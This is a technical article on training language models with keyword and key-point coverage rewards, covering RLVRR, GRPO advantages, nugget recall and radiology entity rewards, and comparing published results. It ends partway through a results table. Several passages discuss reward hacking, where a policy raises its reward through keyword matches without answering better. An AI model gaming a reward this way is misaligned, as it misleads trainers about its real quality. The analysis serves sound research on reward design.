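# Key-point and keyword coverage as a training reward for language models: gaming and paraphrase

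## What is a coverage reward, and why train on one?

A coverage reward scores a language model's answer during training by breaking a known good answer into points and checking how many of them the model's answer contains. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built such rewards for explanations, reports and customer support, where no program can mark an answer right or wrong the way it can mark a sum. However, a model can include the right words without answering well, and a correct answer worded differently can earn nothing.

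### A small example

A reference answer is one that the trainers accept as good, whether a person or a stronger model wrote it. The one below answers the question "Why does ice float on water?"

"Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. Hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice, so water expands as it freezes."

This reference makes three key points. A key point is one statement or idea that a good answer should contain. A simple program cannot look for ideas, so the trainers also pick keywords, which are words or short phrases from the reference that stand for a key point during checking. Suppose the model answers, "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it and floats."

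| Key point | Keywords | Keywords in the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Density: ice is less dense than liquid water | less dense | less dense |
| Structure: hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice | hydrogen bonds; open lattice | none |
| Expansion: water expands as it freezes | expands; freezes | expands; freezes |

Direct matching counts how many of the keywords appear anywhere in the answer, regardless of their order or how often each appears. Here three of the five appear, so the score is 0.6, which seems about right for a sound answer that omits why water expands. Counting whole key points would give two of three, or 0.67. The scores differ because the structure point has two keywords and the density point only one. A plain keyword count therefore gives structure twice the weight of density, even though density is the actual reason ice floats.

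Semantic matching, the alternative to comparing strings, checks whether a key point is present by meaning. It can use embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings), an entailment model (which estimates whether one text implies another), or a judge (a language model that reads the answer and decides whether it satisfies the key point).

### How a score changes a model

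Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it for the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model being trained is usually called the policy. The policy generates several answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt. The reward gives each rollout a score, and an update to the policy's weights makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with other prompts. The policy never needs to see the reference answer, because that answer can influence training through the reward alone.

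Most of the coverage rewards in the recent literature feed an algorithm named group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt. With G rollouts and rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the rollout up and a negative one pushes it down, while a separate penalty term discourages the policy from drifting far from an earlier copy of itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a group size of 16.

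For example, if the ice answer above scores 0.6 in a small group of four rollouts, and the other three score 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The 0.6 answer then gets an advantage of 0.30, the complete answer gets 1.51, and the two poor ones get −0.90 each.

Under this formula, a group in which every rollout has the same reward produces no learning, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic reward checks. A pass-or-fail check on a hard prompt can easily give every rollout a zero. A coverage reward gives partial credit, so it can still score some weak rollouts higher than others.

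The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages for prompts whose rewards vary little. If three ice answers score 0.6 and a fourth scores 0.8 because it happens to contain one more keyword, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, which is more than the complete answer earned in the mixed group. The advantage also applies equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout, so everything surrounding the keywords in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely too, whether or not it is useful.

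### Why open-ended answers lack a cheap check

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a short program can do the scoring. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model must put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule can compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. With these rewards and an equally weighted one for formatting, an early version of the model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition during training. The method is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

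Even these checks make mistakes. A program that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically equivalent to the reference. But these tasks have at least one right result to check for, and a better program can avoid many of the mistakes.

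The ice question has no such result. *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a paper on training without reference answers, points out that equally strong answers to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways, so no practical rule covers them all. An answer often has to meet more than one requirement, too. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, give the example of a reply to a harmful request, which should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer something safer. A reply can do three of those four things, and checking a single final answer would not show which three.

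Trainers already had two ways to deal with such tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns to imitate the whole reference answer. The loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to each reference token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. This method is stable and doesn't require scoring rollouts, but it gives "so" and "as it" in the ice reference the same weight as "less dense", and it gives no credit to a different sentence that explains the matter equally well.

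The other way is a learned reward model, a second network trained to estimate how good an answer is from pairs in which a person or another model preferred one answer over the other. It can score answers to any prompt, in any wording. DeepSeek built one from 66,000 such pairs for general prompts, but didn't use learned reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its training reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Even for general prompts, *DeepSeek-R1* used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because training on it for longer risked reward hacking.

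A coverage reward has something in common with each of these methods. It can be seen as an extension of the mathematics check to more than one criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which trains on weighted lists of criteria, treats exact-answer checking as the special case of a list with one entry. Like supervised fine-tuning, a coverage reward relies on a reference answer, but it uses only the parts that carry the content and leaves the policy free to arrange the rest. Its scores are easier to explain than those of a learned reward model, because anyone can see which keywords were missing from the answer that scored 0.6. Jiang and colleagues, whose method RLVRR scores both keywords and style, present its appeal as combining the exploration of reinforcement learning with the reliability of imitation. Their keyword check also needs no second model in memory during training.

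Some evidence suggests that itemised scoring is also steadier. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that existing reward models for long answers gave the same answer noticeably different scores on repeated runs, and often ranked answers differently from people. This supports breaking a judgement into small questions, but it is little evidence that the questions chosen are the right ones.

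The drawback of this method is that the list of key points becomes the working definition of a good answer. Someone might correctly explain that a floating body displaces its own weight of water, which is highly relevant, and earn nothing for it because the reference answer about ice doesn't mention displacement.

### From measuring answers to training on the measure

Researchers counted key points in answers long before anyone trained a language model on the count. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) traces the practice to the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, a series of shared evaluations for search technology. Human assessors listed the facts, or "nuggets", that belonged in an answer and marked each as "vital" (a good answer must have it) or "okay" (good to have, but not essential). According to *LANCER* (2026), a paper on retrieving documents for long reports, the share of nuggets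 found was the main measure for definition questions, and later work extended the idea to summaries. *The Great Nugget Recall* uses language models both to list the nuggets and to check answers for them.

The measure took its modern form in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers using documents fetched by a search. *Evaluating Long-Context & Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Key Point Recall* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 280 questions, each with five retrieved documents. It defines a key point as a concise, self-contained piece of information that is necessary and sufficient for a complete and accurate answer, and compares key points to the items for which an examiner awards marks. The definition presumably applies to the set of key points, since no single point could be sufficient by itself. To compute Key Point Recall, a language model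 extracts the key points from the documents, and a judge scores each one 1 if the evaluated model's answer entails it and 0 if not. The score for a question is the fraction of its key points that the answer entails, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

In that work, automatic extraction and filtering produced 3,651 candidate key points for the 280 questions. Human annotators kept only 2,055 (56.3%) and rejected the rest because the documents did not support them or they were not really key points. This check is feasible for a benchmark of that size but usually not for a training set with thousands of prompts. Without it, a key point that should not be on the list earns reward in every rollout that contains it.

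Rewarding overlap with a reference also predates the current systems. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) trained summarisation models on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and on a variant that focuses on salient words. Compared with plain ROUGE, the variant produced summaries that included more of the important content but rephrased slightly less. The paper suggests that the drop in rephrasing was probably due to the model copying more names and similar items from the source.

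Wang and colleagues combined the two lines by using nugget recall as a GRPO reward. Their system extracts nuggets from the web pages retrieved for a question, merges duplicates into one checklist, and rewards each rollout for the share of the checklist it covers, reducing the reward for answers over a set length. They trained on 10,000 questions and discarded the human-written answers that came with them. More recently, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) applied the idea to customer support. It splits human operators' replies into separate claims, drops those it finds too little evidence for, and rewards the policy partly for covering the rest.

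A measure that works well for evaluation may still fail as a reward. The models that Qi and colleagues tested had not trained against Key Point Recall, so a high score was a fair sign that an answer used its documents. Once the score is the reward, training favours whatever raises it, even if the answer makes no better use of its documents.

### Recall, precision and two kinds of error

Coverage is a form of recall, the share of the expected key points that an answer makes. Precision is the share of the answer's statements that are correct, or at least supported by the sources. The example answer about ice makes two of the three key points, so its recall is 0.67, and nothing in it is wrong, so its precision is 1. Adding the sentence "Ice also floats because it contains no salt" would lower its precision but not its recall, so a reward based only on coverage would not penalize the false statement.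 The customer-support work therefore uses a judge that compares all the rollouts for a dialogue and gives each one a precision score and a coverage score.

The check can also go wrong in two ways. A false positive gives credit for a key point that the answer does not make. For example, "Ice is not less dense than water" gets credit for the point about density because it contains the keyword "less dense". A false negative denies credit for a key point that the answer does make, as when "a block of ice weighs less than the same volume of water" gets no credit because the keyword is missing. The false-positive rate is the share of absent key points that the check credits, and the false-negative rate is the share of present key points that it misses.

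GRPO trains the model on both the checker's false positives and its false negatives. Gupta and Joshi observe that it amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. A false negative has the opposite effect. If the checker gives a correct paraphrase a score of 0 in a group whose mean is 0.5, the paraphrase gets a negative advantage, and the update makes it less likely the next time the question comes up.

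## How is a keyword reward built and calculated?

How often a keyword check makes these errors depends on how the trainers pick the keywords and how a program compares them. Jiang and colleagues give one of the fullest published accounts of both in their paper on RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A language model prepares the keywords before training. During training, only regular expressions (search patterns for text) and short Python programs run.

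### From a question to its keywords

RLVRR's training set has 10,000 open-ended prompts with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The same model prepares the reward in two steps. First, given only the question, it lists the key points that an assistant must take into account when answering. Then, given the question, the key points and the reference answer, it picks keywords from the reference for each key point. Each keyword can be at most two words long. On average, the keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text.

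The key points in the ice example came from the reference answer. RLVRR would derive them from the question "Why does ice float on water?" alone, so the list might be "compare the densities of ice and water", "describe the structure of ice" and "explain what happens to the volume of water when it freezes". These are closer to topics than to statements, and the reference supplies what a good answer says about each. One advantage is that the list can include a key point the reference neglects, but this doesn't help the policy much. A key point that the reference never addresses has no keywords, so the answer about displacement would still earn nothing for it.

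The procedure assumes that a model can tell what matters in an answer from the question alone, and that one or two words can stand for a statement. The second assumption is reasonable for names, dates and technical terms. It is weaker for relations, since "less dense" doesn't specify which substance is less dense. RLVRR also assumes that the other 85% of the reference is mostly phrasing, which the policy can change freely. Going through key points first, instead of taking keywords straight from the reference, raised the trained model's average benchmark score by 0.9 points.

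### Counting keywords in order

For each key point, a program searches the reference and the rollout for the keywords and writes down every occurrence in the order in which it appears. This produces two sequences. Call the reference's sequence Z_m and the rollout's sequence Y_m, where m is the number of the key point. If there are M key points, the content reward is

r_c = (1/M) × Σ_m [ len(LCS(Z_m, Y_m)) / max(len(Z_m), len(Y_m)) ]

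where len is the number of items in a sequence and LCS is the longest common subsequence. A subsequence keeps some of the items in their original order and may skip others. The longest common subsequence of two sequences is therefore the longest list of items that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps.

A program can find its length by comparing the sequences one item at a time. Let L(i, j) be the length for the first i items of one sequence and the first j items of the other, with L = 0 if either is empty. If item i of the first sequence matches item j of the second, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

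Suppose a rollout gives this correct explanation: "Ice is less dense than liquid water, so it floats. Its molecules sit in an open lattice because hydrogen bonds hold them there, and water therefore expands as it freezes." All five keywords are present, so direct matching gives a score of 1. For the structure point, however, the reference has the sequence (hydrogen bonds, open lattice), and the rollout reverses it. The longest common subsequence therefore contains only one of the two keywords, and the point scores 1/2. The other two points each score 1, so the content reward is (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83.

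The table compares this answer with the shorter one from the first example, which left out the structure of ice, and with a complete answer that repeats a keyword.

| Answer | Density | Structure | Expansion | Ordered matching | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, but names the lattice before the bonds | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Omits the structure of ice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
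| Complete and in order, but says "less dense" twice | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The second answer mentions expansion before density, the reverse of the reference, but loses no reward. Jiang and colleagues call their reward a "reward chain", but the formula only compares order within a key point, so the policy can arrange the key points in any order. The second answer also scores slightly higher than under direct matching because every key point now has the same weight, regardless of how many keywords it has. Equal weighting removes the accidental double weight for structure, but it assumes that all key points matter equally. The density of ice directly answers the question, yet it has the same weight as the lattice.

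Whether order within a key point should matter depends on the keywords. If the density point had the keywords "ice", "less dense" and "water", the false statement "Water is less dense than ice" would score 1 by direct matching and only 0.33 by ordered matching. Order affects the meaning here, but the true statement "Compared with water, ice is less dense" would score only 0.67. In the key point about hydrogen bonds and the lattice, the order only reflects sentence structure. RLVRR cannot distinguish these cases, so it always treats the reference's order as correct.

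Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives the lower of two fractions: the share of the reference's keyword occurrences that the rollout matches in order, and the share of the rollout's keyword occurrences that match the reference. A rollout therefore loses reward for omitting keywords and for repeating them. In the table, the third answer loses half of the density point because it mentions density again in its last sentence, as many writers would.

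Repetition in the reference also affects the score. If "less dense" appears twice in the reference, a concise answer that uses it once gets 0.5 for the point. Jiang and colleagues consider sensitivity to repetition an advantage of the longest common subsequence, and it does remove the simplest way to raise a keyword count. When they replaced ordered matching with direct matching, training failed badly. But repetitions in the reference are probably often accidental, and the reward trains the policy to copy them.

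### Three references for each prompt

A single reference gives only one set of words in one order, so RLVRR uses three references for each prompt and extracts keywords from each. For every key point, it calculates the score against all three references and keeps the highest. The content reward is the average of these highest scores.

This works because the key points come from the question, so the same list applies to all three references. Suppose a second reference reads, "Ice has a lower density than water. Its molecules form an open lattice with hydrogen bonds between them, which takes up more room." Its keywords might be "lower density" for the first point, "open lattice" and "hydrogen bonds" for the second, and "more room" for the third. Against this reference alone, the rollout that names the lattice first would score (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33. But the program can take the score for the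 second point from this reference and the scores for the other two from the first reference, which raises the total to 1.

For each key point, the rollout has to use wording that appears in at least one reference, but it doesn't have to resemble any one reference as a whole. This approach assumes that three references cover most of the good ways to make a point. If the same model writes all three, they may share phrases that model uses often, and so cover fewer ways than references from three independent writers would. In RLVRR's own tests, using three references instead of one improved the average benchmark score by only 0.4 points.

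### Style, and how it combines with content

The keywords place almost no limits on the rest of the text, so RLVRR adds a second reward for style. GPT-4o-mini reads a reference answer and writes three to six small Python functions. Each function checks one measurable property of an answer, such as its length, the number of paragraphs, or the use of headings, lists and bold text, and returns true or false. The prompt rules out checks on facts or relevance and asks for some tolerance, so a length check should accept a range of word counts. GPT-4o-mini also gives each check a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The style reward is the sum of the weights of the checks that the rollout passes:

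r_s = Σ_n w_n × c_n

where w_n is the weight of check n, and c_n is 1 if the rollout passes and 0 if it fails.

The ice reference is a single paragraph of 25 words. Its checks might require 15 to 40 words (weight 0.5), a single paragraph (0.3) and no lists or headings (0.2). The rollout about the open lattice passes all three, so r_s = 1.

The total reward is the average of the two parts, (r_c + r_s)/2. With one reference, that rollout gets (0.83 + 1)/2 = 0.92.

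Averaging content and style equally is a strong assumption about what makes an answer good. An answer that covers all three key points in a 60-word bulleted list gets 1 for content and 0 for style, so its reward is 0.5. A tidy 25-word paragraph about something else gets the same reward, with 0 for content and 1 for style, so GRPO would treat the two as equally good. In practice, the policy may learn to pass the style checks early, and once every rollout in a group passes them, only content separates the rollouts. The training curves fit this account, since the style reward levelled off after about 60 steps while the content reward kept rising slowly.

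The style checks also treat the reference's format as the right one. This seems sensible for length, because a limit leaves less room for padding, but it is harder to defend for the number of paragraphs. The published cost figures list one set of style checks per prompt, so a rollout can apparently match any of three references in content but must match one particular reference in format. Jiang and colleagues say that the content reward implicitly captures tone and similar qualities, but it is hard to see how a few one- or two-word keywords could do so.

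### The filter and the price

GPT-4o-mini can pick poor keywords or write faulty code, so Jiang and colleagues score each reference with its own reward. They drop the item if the content and style scores are both below 0.7, because such low scores for the reference are a clear sign of a mistake in the reward.

The content half of this filter is weaker than it looks because it compares a sequence with itself, so the longest common subsequence is the whole sequence and the score is 1. A key point can fail only if none of its keywords appear in the reference, assuming that an empty comparison counts as 0. The content score therefore falls below 0.7 only if more than 30% of the key points have no keywords in the reference. The filter can't detect keywords that appear in the reference but miss the point. The rule as stated also removes an item only if both scores are low, so an item with sound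 keywords but broken style checks stays in the training set.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that the preparation costs $21.36 for 10,000 prompts, or about a fifth of a cent per prompt, at GPT-4o-mini prices.

| Preparation step | Number of items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Additional references | 20,000 | $8.33 |
| Key points | 10,000 | $1.71 |
| Keywords | 30,000 | $7.06 |
| Style checks | 10,000 | $4.26 |

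About $13 of this pays for the two additional references per prompt and their keywords. The estimate apparently excludes any items that the filter removed and the first reference for each prompt, which would add about $4 at the same rate. Even several times the amount would be small compared with the cost of the eight data-centre GPUs used for training.

A training step with RLVRR took 122.42 seconds on average. A step with random numbers as rewards, which take almost no computation, took 121.56 seconds, so calculating the RLVRR reward added 0.71% to the run time. A learned reward model added 8.28%, and a GPT-4o-mini judge that checked each rollout against a rubric added 6.05%. These measurements come from a policy with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. These increases are all modest, and the stronger practical argument for keywords may be that they don't require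 memory for a second model or a paid judge for every rollout.

### Matching entities in radiology reports

Researchers in radiology built related rewards several years earlier, for models that write reports from chest X-rays. The reference answer is the report that a radiologist wrote about the same images. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, used a named entity recogniser, a model that finds terms of a particular kind in a text, to list the anatomical and disease terms in each report. If the rollout has a entities, the reference has b, and c of them are in both, then precision is c/a, recall is c/b, and the reward is their harmonic mean:

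reward = 2c / (a + b)

In their example, the two texts share only "pleural" and "effusion" and the reward is 0.33, which implies that their entity counts add up to 12. The formula ignores order. It also penalizes a mismatch in length less than RLVRR's does. If one text had four entities and the other eight, dividing the two shared entities by the length of the longer list, as RLVRR does, would give 0.25 instead of 0.33.

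More importantly, RLVRR looks only for keywords on its list, whereas the entity recogniser picks up any medical term in the rollout. A disease that the radiologist never mentioned therefore lowers precision and, with it, the reward. With this kind of scoring, a false addition like the earlier claim that ice floats because it contains no salt would also lower the reward. Penalising extra terms is feasible here because chest X-ray reports draw on a fairly narrow vocabulary, and a report that names more diseases than the radiologist found is usually worse. An answer to a general question may contain many correct and useful terms that the reference lacks, and the same formula would penalise them.

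Exact entity matching still doesn't distinguish affirming a finding from denying it. In the same example, the model's report describes a growing effusion (a build-up of fluid) around the left lung and the radiologist reports none, yet "pleural" and "effusion" match. Miura and colleagues therefore built a second reward that adds an entailment model. For each entity, it compares the sentence containing the entity with the most similar sentence in the other report. The entity doesn't count if the two sentences contradict each other, but it does count if the other report's sentence entails this one, even when the exact term is missing there.

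This version depends on an entailment model that works on radiology text. A model trained only on an existing medical dataset classified 53.3% of radiology sentence pairs correctly, and adding radiology examples to the training data raised this to 77.8%. Training with the entity reward also included ordinary imitation of the reference and a reward for general similarity to it, which helped constrain the rest of the text, much as the style reward does in RLVRR.

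### Adding labels and relations

Another way to handle negation is to include it in the item being matched. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, used a model trained on RadGraph, a set of 500 reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations between them. The model labels each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. "Effusion" in "no effusion" is labeled definitely absent, so it doesn't match an effusion that the other report describes as present.

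They tested three versions of the reward, all of which take the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

- The first version matches each entity together with its label.
- The second also requires agreement on whether the entity has any relation to another entity.
- The third requires the same type of relation and the same target, for example that the effusion is located at the same part of the body.

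The second version did better than the third on most measures, even though the third checks the most meaning. On a standard test of whether reports identify five common findings correctly, the model trained with the second version scored 62.2 and the one trained with the third scored 51.4. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that the third version is too restrictive, since an entity earns credit only if both the relation and its target match. A stricter formula can represent the meaning better and still be a worse training signal if the model rarely produces output that satisfies it.

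More recent work has not settled on one level of strictness. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages three RadGraph scores that correspond to these levels, so a rollout with the right finding but the wrong location gets partial credit. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, use BLEU-4 as the reward instead of rewarding entities. BLEU-4 measures overlap in sequences of up to four words, and they chose it because it varied little and tended to move in the same direction as clinical measures. They still included a RadGraph score in the validation measure they used to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

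### When one keyword decides the score

Some questions have an answer that is little more than a name. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) trains search agents, which look up information over many steps, and rewards them for mentioning known entities in their reasoning. It uses exact string matching because these entities are short and unambiguous and a judge would slow down training. Entities that only appear in the retrieved pages don't count, because the reward is for recognising what matters in those pages.

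In *RAIDEN-R1*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use keywords to train models that play a character in a conversation. The reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 otherwise. Among the simplest questions, they keep only those with exactly one valid keyword, which must name a distinct entity. They also have four models answer the question and accept the keyword only if it appears in all four answers.

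RLVRR uses multiple references in nearly the opposite way. It gives credit for matching any one of them, so each additional reference makes the check more tolerant. In *RAIDEN-R1*, each additional answer can only remove keywords, so the few that remain are likely to be ones a correct answer can hardly avoid. This makes a false negative less likely but restricts the method to questions with a narrow answer. Wang, Sun and colleagues exclude yes-or-no questions from this group.

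For answers with more variation, a language model expands the keyword into equivalent terms, and a second model removes irrelevant ones. A generated Python function then accepts any rollout that contains at least one of the remaining terms. For a question about which city in Fujian province a character comes from, the function accepts both the answer, Fuzhou, and the city's nicknames. Wang, Sun and colleagues first run each function on ten existing answers, and keep the question only if the function's verdicts match a language model's more than 70% of the time. Unlike RLVRR's filter, this tests the function on answers other than the reference, where most of its mistakes would occur.

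## Do models trained on keyword coverage give better answers?

The published results favour keyword coverage, but its lead over other training methods is small, and another language model did most of the grading. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained the same small models with RLVRR and with several alternatives.

### RLVRR against other training methods

Their main starting point was Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a three-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned as an assistant. The reinforcement learning runs differed only in their reward. Each used GRPO for one pass over 10,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt.

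They tested the trained models on five open-ended benchmarks, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge wherever one was needed. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the judge compares the model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the percentage of wins. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for answer length. In MT-Bench, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. IFEval uses programs to check whether an answer follows explicit instructions about wording and format, and FollowBench uses both programs and the judge to check several kinds of constraint.

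The table gives the average score over the five benchmarks, for three of the starting models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU (word overlap with the reference) | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
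| GRPO, rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR has the highest average in every column, 2.0 to 2.5 points above the reward model. Its lead over supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many examples is smaller, at 0.6, 1.3 and 1.5 points. Jiang and colleagues call this lead substantial, which seems generous for the 3B model, where the larger fine-tuning run did better on AlpacaEval 2 (25.1 against 23.7) and the paper reports averages over three runs without any measure of spread. The average is also rough because it mixes four percentages with MT-Bench's rating out of 10, so a full point on MT-Bench moves it by only 0.2.

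Results on other tasks may be a better argument for RLVRR over the larger fine-tuning run. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 3B model's score fell from 66.8 to 60.4 after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, but was 67.9 after RLVRR. RLVRR also needed only 30,000 reference answers.

Much of the jump from 9.6 to 31.1 seems to come from learning to respond to a prompt at all, which many sensible rewards can teach. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 3B model only on 10,000 mathematics problems, with the usual check on the final answer, its open-ended average still rose to 22.6. The results for models that already follow instructions avoid this problem. RLVRR raised the official instruction-tuned version of the 3B model from 29.3 to 36.4, and the 7B version from 41.0 to 46.4. Training with the reward model instead brought them to 33.7 and 44.5.

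The same experiment included a mixed run, in which the answer check scored 5,000 mathematics problems and RLVRR scored 5,000 open-ended prompts. The resulting model averaged 51.9 on six mathematics benchmarks, the same as the model trained only on mathematics, and 30.7 on the open-ended benchmarks. When a reward model scored the open-ended half instead, the averages were 50.4 and 28.2. At least for this one small model, combining keyword rewards with exact answer checks caused almost no loss of performance on either kind of task.

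### How much do the keywords contribute?

RLVRR adds a style reward to its keyword reward, so its overall score doesn't show the effect of keywords alone. Without the keyword reward, the 3B model's average fell from 31.1 to 18.1, lower than that of the model trained only on mathematics. Without the style reward, it fell only to 28.3, so the keyword reward matters more. Training with the rubric judge also gave 28.3, and training with the reward model gave 28.8. Keywords alone therefore did about as well as the alternatives, and RLVRR's lead depends on the style checks.

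Removing the style reward lowered scores mostly on the two benchmarks where a judge compares answers. Arena-Hard fell from 35.3 to 28.5 and AlpacaEval 2 from 23.7 to 19.6, while IFEval and FollowBench each fell by 1.1 points. Part of RLVRR's advantage is therefore probably better presentation, which readers also care about but which is different from covering more of the key points.

Another test kept the style reward and changed how the keywords were chosen. One version picked 15% of the reference's words at random, after removing very common words such as "the". Another used TF-IDF, a standard formula that favours words frequent in one text but rare in others.

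| What the content reward looks for | Average for the 3B model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (style reward only) | 18.1 |
| Random words, 15% of the reference | 27.0 |
| TF-IDF words, 15% of the reference | 27.4 |
| TF-IDF words, 30% of the reference | 27.2 |
| Keywords that a language model picks straight from the reference | 30.2 |
| Keywords that a language model picks for each key point | 31.1 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen keywords are better than many poor ones, and the last two rows of the table support this. However, the full content reward adds 13.0 points, and random words alone add 8.9 of them. This suggests that about two-thirds of the gain comes from overlapping with the reference in roughly the same order, and the rest from choosing words that express the right concepts. Order, or at least the limit on repetition that comes with it, seems necessary, because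 well-chosen keywords did not help when the reward simply counted them.

A weakness of this reading is that random words from a good answer still reflect its content. In the 25-word ice reference, 15% is about four words, and a draw might give "dense", "molecules", "water" and "expands". A policy that learned to use those words in that order would have to produce answers on roughly the right subject. A more direct test would train on random words without the style reward, or on well-chosen keywords in shuffled order, but Jiang and colleagues report neither. Still, if a random selection works this well, a good benchmark score is weak evidence that the key points were well chosen.

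Jiang and colleagues found little sign that the policy learns to copy the reference, which is a risk when much of the reward is overlap with it. They used embeddings to compare the trained models' answers with references for 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 new ones. Similarity fell from 0.84 on the training prompts to 0.78 on the new ones for RLVRR, and from 0.85 to 0.76 for supervised fine-tuning, so RLVRR carried over slightly better. They also sampled five answers to each benchmark prompt. The overlap among the five was 24.0 with RLVRR and 23.9 with the reward model, so the keywords didn't make the answers noticeably more uniform.

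### Rewarding overlap with the whole reference

Since random words do so well, trainers might skip the keywords and compare whole texts. Several groups have tried this with older measures. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words and lowers the score if the rollout is too short. ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence of words in the two texts, so RLVRR's content reward is close to ROUGE-L restricted to keywords. BERTScore compares the words' embeddings in context, so a synonym can earn credit.

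In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked how well BLEU agrees with people. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five references matched the user's preference 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with eight billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Agreement depended on the quality of the reference: with a single reference from a strong model such as GPT-4o, it was above 72%, but with one from a model of half a billion parameters it was 60.9%, worse than choosing by length.

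They then used BLEU as the reward for GRPO on 5,000 prompts. The table gives their averages over four benchmarks, again with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. These benchmarks differ from Jiang and colleagues' five, so the two sets of averages aren't comparable.

| Starting model | Before | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
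| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after initial fine-tuning | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Chang and colleagues describe BLEU as competitive with the reward model. That is fair for the 7B and Llama models, but BLEU was 2.4 points behind on the 3B model. Supervised fine-tuning also did better than BLEU on both Qwen models when it ran for as many steps. Reinforcement learning may still have improved accuracy. The BLEU-trained 7B model scored higher on an automatic fact-checking measure than both the fine-tuned and the reward-model versions on two of three question sets, though the fine-tuned version in this comparison had only one pass of fine-tuning.

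Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result for overlap rewards in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They built PrefBERT, a small model trained on 19,000 rated examples to score an answer against a reference. They then trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models using PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore or a general reward model as the reward. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to a sample of 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 4 or higher for the 3B model.

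| Reward | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% |
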